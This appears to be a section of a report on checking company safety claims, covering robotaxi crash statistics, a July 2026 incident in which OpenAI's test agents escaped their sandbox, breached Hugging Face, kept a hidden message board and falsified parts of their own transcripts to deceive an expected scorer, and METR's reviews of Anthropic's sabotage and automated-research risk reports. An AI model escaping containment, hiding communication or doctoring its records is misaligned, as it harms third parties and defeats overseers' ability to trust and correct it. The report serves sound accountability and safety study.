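The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of trying to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Quinn Emanuel had worked for Cruise and GM and had not interviewed the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted shortly after the firm's report was released that it covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's (Smith, 2024).

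The case also raised doubts about Cruise's other reports. The company reviewed them itself and added missing details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. When NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, it listed four incidents, two of which were known only through social media.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes the most detailed safety figures in the industry. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page compares their crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas:

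| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes. At human drivers' crash rate, they would have been in about 1,020. These figures count crashes regardless of who caused them.

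The human rate comes from police crash records and government estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely by location. For example, the human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the injury rate by counting every 68 reported crashes as 100.

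That last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes. The airbag comparison uses no adjustment and also shows an 82 percent reduction.

Waymo supplies the mileage, and outsiders cannot check it against the cars' odometers. But the human injury rate is 5.6 times Waymo's, so Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold for the advantage to disappear. Omitted crashes are a more realistic concern. Waymo says it has to report every crash with an alleged injury, but the 2025 order does not require a report if another car bumps a robotaxi, the damage is under $1,000 and a passenger has a sore neck but does not go to hospital. Waymo may report such crashes anyway. Leaving them out could matter, because about half of Waymo's injury crashes involve one vehicle hitting another from behind.

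The comparison counts drunk and distracted drivers and older cars on the human side, so it does not show whether Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. It also does not adjust for the time of day. The data cover too few Waymo miles to compare deaths, since US roads have only about one death per 80 million miles driven.

Waymo's own researchers described the method in three company-funded, peer-reviewed papers. One developed the benchmarks for human drivers. Another found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 7.1 million miles, and the third made the comparison for eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles. Peer reviewers can judge a method, but they do not normally verify a company's mileage.

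*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars and human drivers, which requires no mileage data. If a company prevents most crashes at intersections but fewer of other kinds, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of its total than of human drivers' total. The results are in the same direction as Waymo's. This supports the pattern but not the 82 percent figure, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

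In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, used mileage that companies had filed with California regulators to compare crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was lower than that of human Uber drivers, while Cruise's was much higher. Each company had driven only about a million driverless miles or fewer, but the study shows that this kind of comparison can produce an unfavorable result for a company.

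### Insurance claims as a second source

People who are injured or have property damaged in a crash have a financial reason to make a claim, whether or not the company reports the crash. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes. Over 25.3 million miles in four cities, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of recent car models, the figures were 86 and 90 percent.

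Insurance claims also partly reflect fault, since people usually claim against the driver they hold responsible. Waymo's crash figures include crashes regardless of fault, so the two sources measure different things, but their results still agree.

The study is only partly independent. Swiss Re supplied the human claims data, Waymo supplied the mileage, and employees of both companies wrote the paper. The injury result is also based on two claims against Waymo, compared with the 26 expected at the human rate. A few more claims would noticeably change the percentage, but not the overall conclusion.

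### The same crashes under two denominators

Crash rates can mislead even when every crash and mile is real. Suppose a company's cars had 60 crashes in a year, all with the automated system on. The fleet drove 100 million miles that year, but the system was on for only 20 million of them. Human drivers on the same roads have one crash per million miles.

- Divided by all miles, the company has 0.6 crashes per million miles and looks 40 percent safer than people.
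- Divided by the miles with the system on, it has 3 per million and looks three times as dangerous.

The second figure is the right one, because the system could not have caused a crash while it was off.

The human crash rate used for comparison can also be wrong. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers by the first figure and better by the second. Waymo is right to argue for the second, because a company counts a crash each time one of its cars is in one, so the fair comparison is how often an average human-driven car is in a crash.

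### Tesla's comparison group

Tesla has long published a much simpler comparison. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, against a US average of one per 702,000 miles, which made Autopilot appear about nine times safer.

Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose people have 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 on city streets, and drive the same number of miles on each. The national average would then be 1.25. If a driver-assistance system does 90 percent of its miles on highways, people driving that same mix of roads would average 0.65. A system with 0.8 crashes per million miles would therefore have a lower crash rate than the national average but a higher one than people on the roads where it drives.

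Tesla counted mainly crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, whereas the national figure included many milder crashes recorded by police. Tesla's cars were also newer than average. A human driver supervises Autopilot and can prevent a crash, so Tesla's figures measure the driver and the software together.

Noah Goodall, an engineer at a state transport research council in Virginia, reanalysed Tesla's earlier figures. Tesla drivers using Autopilot had appeared to crash 43 percent less often than those with only basic safety features. After he adjusted for the amount of highway driving, the difference fell to 10 percent.

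Tesla says its crash count is cautious because it includes crashes in which Autopilot switched off within five seconds before impact and crashes in which another driver hit the Tesla. This addresses the suspicion that Tesla undercounts crashes, but not the objection about highways. In late 2025, Tesla began publishing figures for its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), with separate results for highways and other roads. This is an improvement, though Tesla still supplies the data on both crashes and miles driven.

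Tesla withheld its crash narratives as confidential in the federal data released in 2025, including those for the robotaxi service it launched in Austin that June. Readers could learn that a car had hit a fixed object, but not what maneuver it was making. When The Washington Post sued NHTSA for information that Tesla wanted to keep secret, Tesla told the court that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its software worked. That may be true, but the public needs the same information to judge the software. Waymo lets NHTSA publish its narratives and still competes in the same market.

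### Records that the company does not keep

A serious collision can produce a police report, hospital records, insurance claims, a towing bill and bystander video. NHTSA says it does not treat most crash details as confidential because such records are widely available. Waymo gets police reports through public records requests and uses them to decide which injuries were serious.

Researchers can use these records to test whether the federal data is complete. For example, they could check how many of the crashes in police reports that mention a Waymo car also appear in the federal data. Hospital and insurance files could reveal injuries that never reached the police, although privacy rules restrict access to them. The method works worst for small incidents, because a near miss or a robotaxi scraping a post at night may leave no record except the car's own.

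Outside records also contain errors. After the Cruise crash, the fire department's first statement left out the Nissan, and that omission helped start the false story that Cruise was eager to correct. A company's sensor data can be more accurate than anything an outsider has, so investigators need it as well as outside records.

Many AI incidents leave no record outside the company where they happen. If a coding agent deletes files on a developer's own computers and staff restore them from a backup, nobody else will notice. The same is true if a model cheats on an internal safety test, hides its reasoning from a monitor or tries to leave its test environment. Even when another organisation is affected, as in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, most of the detail may come from a company's own logs. Some laws now require frontier developers to report certain incidents, but regulators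 have no police reports to compare with the developers' reports.

Harm to users can go unrecorded too. If someone follows a chatbot's bad medical advice and ends up in hospital, the doctor will record the illness but probably not the conversation. The developer may have the conversation but not know that anyone fell ill. Incidents in which an agent spends money or sends emails are easier to check, because the bank or the recipient also has a record.

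## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were working through ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, and ran in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI, they escaped, found login credentials that people had left exposed online, and ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. They also copied four private code repositories. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

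Unlike most incidents during internal tests, this one also left records at another company.

### How the attack became public

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The two companies then released their accounts in stages, as Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*:

| Date | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent attacked it earlier that week |
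| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account with code and evidence from its systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff tell a security conference that agents had built a secret message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and two outside research groups publish a 91-page one |

For a week, OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents inside OpenAI's systems. Staff who investigated found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

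Hugging Face announced the breach without OpenAI's help, and it might have traced the attack by itself because it held a clue that pointed to OpenAI. This attack is therefore a weaker example than most for an argument Fortune (2026) published in August, that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them.

The early disclosures contained little detail. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing, and that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. The August report said that in late May an OpenAI team had seen an agent use a message board and had seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board again, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios'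 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists these among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

A company has little reason to invent admissions like these, so they are probably correct. It is harder to tell whether they are complete. Forlini noted that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents, and Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning.

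### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, for an independent assessment of how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe both their findings and the conditions they worked under. The three of them spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They interviewed nine researchers, and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. The main terms were:

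- OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they cooperated. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed.
- OpenAI paid no fee but supplied computing credits, of which the investigators used about $400,000 worth.
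- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.

The agreement excluded several subjects that a reader might expect in an accident report: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how the company had responded. The investigators also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

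The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. This practice is useful because readers can see where something is missing and whether the investigators think it matters. The investigators also changed the drafts in response to OpenAI's comments on structure, emphasis and tone, but readers cannot see those changes.

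### Two sets of transcripts

For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Even if every transcript is genuine, such a set can mislead because it leaves out whatever the company did not think to search for.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. It included every transcript from the two models' ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's address, so nobody had to judge which runs were important.

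| | First set | Both sets together |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | about 285 | about 1,300 |
| Method of selection | signs of the break-in | mainly any use of the message board |
| Share of the board's activity | about 30 percent | a little over 90 percent |

After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. Once they had nearly all the runs, they could work out which agents had written and read most of the messages, and in what order. They learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a joint project, was the name of an agent. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

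The investigators had proposed collecting a more complete set of transcripts on 3 August. OpenAI preferred to proceed with the existing ones, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the rest. The draft of 7 August warned that the transcripts seemed to cover only a minority of the activity. On 12 August, OpenAI sent its own estimate of 30 percent and invited the investigators back to see a fuller set. The investigators could not demand evidence, but they could say publicly how much they had not seen, which may have helped change OpenAI's mind.

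### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators measured how complete the transcripts were by comparing them with the message board. An agent, or a script that an agent had set up, must have written each message. If OpenAI had left out a run, that run's messages would still be on the board with no matching transcript.

The investigators drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, leaving out file transfers. An AI agent then searched all the transcripts for the run that had written each one. It found the run and the exact action for 93 messages, and the run but not the action for another six. It could not trace the last message to any run. (A finer breakdown in the report lists seven cases in the middle group instead of six, a slip that hardly affects the result.)

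The investigators concluded that the runs in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. They put the share of activity visible in the transcripts lower, at a little over 90 percent, because many transcripts had gaps or broke off early. A short calculation shows how much a sample of 100 can support. Suppose the missing runs had written 5 percent of all messages. The probability of drawing at most one of their messages would be

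0.95<sup>100</sup> + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>99</sup> ≈ 0.04

A result this good would therefore be unlikely if the set covered only 95 percent. The sample alone is not enough to show that the set covered much more than that.

The test also provides little evidence about agents that posted few or no messages. The board held roughly 63,000 messages, not counting files, so a run that posted ten of them had less than a 2 percent chance of appearing in the sample. A run that only read the board could not appear in it.

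The messages came from a list that might be incomplete, as the nuclear inspectors' containers did. The agents also communicated in other places. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages that passed through the same internal software, but the investigators did not check that figure carefully. When OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had already gained control of the system that stored it and could have changed or deleted messages. The investigators think this unlikely because they saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed.

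Both records came from OpenAI. A company that removed a run and all of its messages would pass the test, though other agents' replies to the missing messages might reveal the deletion. Hugging Face's records provide a better check on correctness, but only on a few points. For instance, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access that day.

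### Records falsified by the agents

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, an agent falsified the record of an action or its result. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive an automated scorer that they expected to read the transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, though OpenAI was not using such a scorer.

The falsified entries the investigators found were all small experiments and easy to recognise. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed several cases they found in other ways. They also looked for larger-scale falsification and found none, but a successful attempt might leave no evidence.

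In the earlier cases of false reporting, from Argentina's inflation rate to China's air monitors, people falsified the data. Here, a developer's logs can be wrong even if it hands them over honestly and in full. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, but that assurance covers only what the company did. Publishing a cryptographic hash of each file would not solve the problem either, because these entries were already false when the system stored them. Similarly, the air monitor in Xi'an correctly recorded its readings after someone had stuffed the sampler with cotton.

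Investigators therefore need records from machines that the agents cannot reach, such as another company's server logs. In this case they could also compare the agents' actions with their reasoning, in which the agents often discussed the tampering openly. A search found no evidence that agents had doctored their reasoning to fool the scorer. This comparison may become less useful with newer models. In a letter of 9 September, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out that OpenAI itself had described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable" (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

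The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions as a test, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes. Other estimates could be hours off, so the order of some events is uncertain.

### An analyst that had taken part in the attack

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

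The investigators caught some errors. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

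The press had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Sol's role matters most for this finding, which did the most to change the public account. The published quotations support it, but Sol had selected many of the passages that the investigators read. Hugging Face recorded the break-in separately, so the evidence for it does not depend on Sol's reading.

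A second model could have repeated a random sample of Sol's searches, as engineering colleges repeated auditors' measurements in Gujarat. A model from another developer would be less likely to share Sol's biases. OpenAI might have refused to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run a model with published weights on its own computers.

### Agent activity on other websites

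While OpenAI was finishing its report, a group of outside researchers was searching the web for traces of unauthorised AI agents. In late August, according to Reuters, they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used the site as a message board for roughly two months. Anyone could read this evidence because the wiki is public and OpenAI does not control it.

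OpenAI told Reuters that this activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. If so, the report could still be complete by its own definition. Volunteers have since found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds are small, much of the evidence is unconfirmed, and the volunteers have not linked most of the new sites to any company. By 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the activity on the German wiki. It promised a framework for disclosing similar events.

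### Criticism of the terms

*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Blumenthal asked OpenAI why it had provided data for such a short period, whether it had refused any requests, and whether the investigators had received anything about the German wiki.

In another objection, *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigations of how a model behaved can help a company defend itself, because they draw attention away from its managers' decisions. The terms that METR and Redwood accepted have this weakness. Their report describes the agents' reasoning at length but does not examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June, so readers have only OpenAI's account of that decision.

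Wijk and colleagues say they accepted the terms because METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, including Anthropic, where it has longer-term access. They also worried that a developer might not invite outsiders after its next serious incident if this investigation was too unpleasant for OpenAI. They acknowledge that these concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing the report, but they stand by its conclusions. The public still learned much more, including the extent of the falsified records, than it would have if METR had turned OpenAI down.

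The investigators also depended on staff who were willing to talk. On 1 October news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety team. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them had worked on the company's investigation. One of those two, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an investigator.

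### Investigators who can compel evidence

METR wants broader investigations. It has proposed that companies track such incidents and that independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, according to The Decoder. The researchers could run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR says it has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

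Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want the government to have a role. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) called for stronger reporting rules. In a later article, quoted by Common Dreams, they compared the incident to plane crashes, train derailments and chemical explosions, after which government investigators can compel evidence, preserve records and tell the public what happened.

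In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes. It can subpoena documents and witnesses. It relies on the aircraft manufacturer's engineers for their expertise but writes the conclusions itself. Courts may not use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from being candid. A similar board for AI could have set its own dates, questioned staff about the 27 June alert and published its findings without OpenAI's approval. It would still have needed OpenAI's engineers to explain the systems, and probably an AI model to read the transcripts.

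A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are already investigating OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August. Attorneys general can demand documents, but they are looking for violations of the law, which gives a company reason to volunteer as little as possible. A coalition of AI policy and safety groups has asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*).

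An air crash board can start work at once because everyone knows that a plane has crashed. In July 2026, Hugging Face raised the alarm. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, a similar board for AI incidents would have found out only if OpenAI or one of its employees had reported it.

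## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, checking the company's arguments that a catastrophe is unlikely. This is harder than investigating an accident, as METR did with OpenAI's agents, because there is no event to reconstruct.

### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic's first report of this kind covered *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model acts on its own against its developer's wishes and so contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It considered nine routes to harm, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also relied on three general claims about Opus 4: that it made too many mistakes on long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and was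 unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), from 20 August a small METR team could read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and could question staff. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. A model penalised for this may learn to stop writing down bad intentions without giving them up, which would make its written reasoning poor evidence of what it intends.

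Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR had no independent way to find this error. It had planned to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but by publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

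METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and 17 minor problems. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the earlier problems. METR also read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and considered the removals reasonable.

### Opus 4.6 and the evidence from ordinary use

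Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR again agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was mainly worried about *evaluation awareness*, where a model detects that it is being tested. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

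METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released the model, so it could not have used it to justify the release.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March. METR published separate reviews of the old and new versions and recommended the first review to readers. This prevents a developer from quietly correcting a weak report and presenting the outside review as an endorsement of the original.

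### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's broader *Risk Report* of February 2026 also covered automated research. A model that could replace researchers might speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic rated the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe in this way as very low. The model had reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests, so the tests could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees.

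The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains. The accurate result was 15 answers below the threshold and one missing answer.

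The survey would have been weak evidence even with a correct count:

- The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which meant anything below a 50 percent chance. Someone who thought the chance was 45 percent would have chosen it.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule out a higher risk category, and one table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
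- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that it pressured them, but saw only summaries of the conversations.
- The sample was small. If Anthropic had chosen 16 people at random and all of them had said no, up to 17 percent of the staff might still have said yes (1 − 0.05<sup>1/16</sup>, at 95 percent confidence).

METR also objected that AI could speed up progress dramatically without replacing researchers. People might still choose the direction of the research while models did all the programming, experiments and analysis.

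In May, METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on this evidence alone. It still accepted the "very low" rating because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because there were no public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer. It also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1 percent.

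### Anthropic corrects its February rating

Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August 2026, revised one of the February ratings. The company had originally rated the risk of its models helping someone make chemical or biological weapons as "very low", but now considered that the risk in February had been low.

The reason was a gap in Anthropic's safeguards, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, programs that block requests for help with such weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nothing in the monitoring records could have alerted staff. In April,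 an outside tip revealed a separate failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had gained access to models they were not supposed to use.

Anthropic then had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the contractors' messages for dangerous content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result depends on how much Sonnet 5 overlooked, and random checks would be unlikely to reveal that. If 100 of the 133 million exchanges were dangerous, someone who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 1 percent chance of finding one.

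The February report was incomplete because Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. METR could not have caught the omission, since its review did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that other similar problems exist. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much the company had volunteered, but his approval presumed that it was not silently leaving out the worst.

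Anthropic also had its model Mythos 5 review a draft of the section on misaligned models, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the section as largely faithful but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised Anthropic for removing an incident that was among the most informative about the models' behaviour. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A model's review of its own safety may be unreliable, but this one identified a specific omission that readers could ask about.

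### Less than a factor of 2

In the same August report, Anthropic wrote that its researchers worked considerably faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a more detailed private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

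The public sentence was true of Anthropic's best estimate, but "less than 2" fits 1.2 as well as 1.97. At 1.2, a company makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 14 months, and at 1.97, as much as it used to make in nearly 24. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. The public version also left out Anthropic's uncertainty about whether the true figure was above or below 2.

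The number 2 mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold there. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, describes a point of "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, Anthropic reaches this point when two conditions hold:

1. Its models' capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
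2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

A measurement error of 1.5 percent would be enough to move an estimate of 1.97 across the threshold. Auditors in Gujarat reported many readings just below the legal limit. A single estimate just below a limit is not a sign of manipulation, but readers need the figure and its margin of error to judge how much the limit still protects them.

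METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### How METR estimated 1.9

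METR also made its own estimate of Anthropic's pace up to October 2026. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year after October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR's main result was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

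The estimate included unreleased Anthropic models, which METR dated by the day most employees could first use them. With only a few recent models, a single unusually good one can look like a lasting change of pace. The newer internal models also scored above the old trend, which made a lasting change more plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at about 1.7.

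The interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, and the result depends more on other choices. With different assumptions about how hard the tasks are, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 could also exaggerate the later increase.

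Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They also relied on other evidence, most of which readers cannot see.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace of progress rose to 1.9 times its earlier rate and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled its research speed could therefore have been true in October, even if overall progress had nearly doubled. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold depends partly on how much of the increase has to come from AI, and the word "plausibly" in the policy can be read in different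 ways.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number. In informal polls in October, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and programmers in its earlier experiment had believed that AI made them faster when it had slowed them down. But a factor of 12 for individuals would not contradict a factor of 2 for the company. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses a simple economic model:

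research progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If labour and computing power matter equally, which nobody has established, labour has to become four times as productive to double research progress with the same computing power. Cotra estimates that research progress had to rise two- to threefold to double the overall pace, because training compute did not speed up. On the same assumption, that requires a four- to ninefold increase in labour. She argues that the increase may now have to be around tenfold, as the easier ideas run out.

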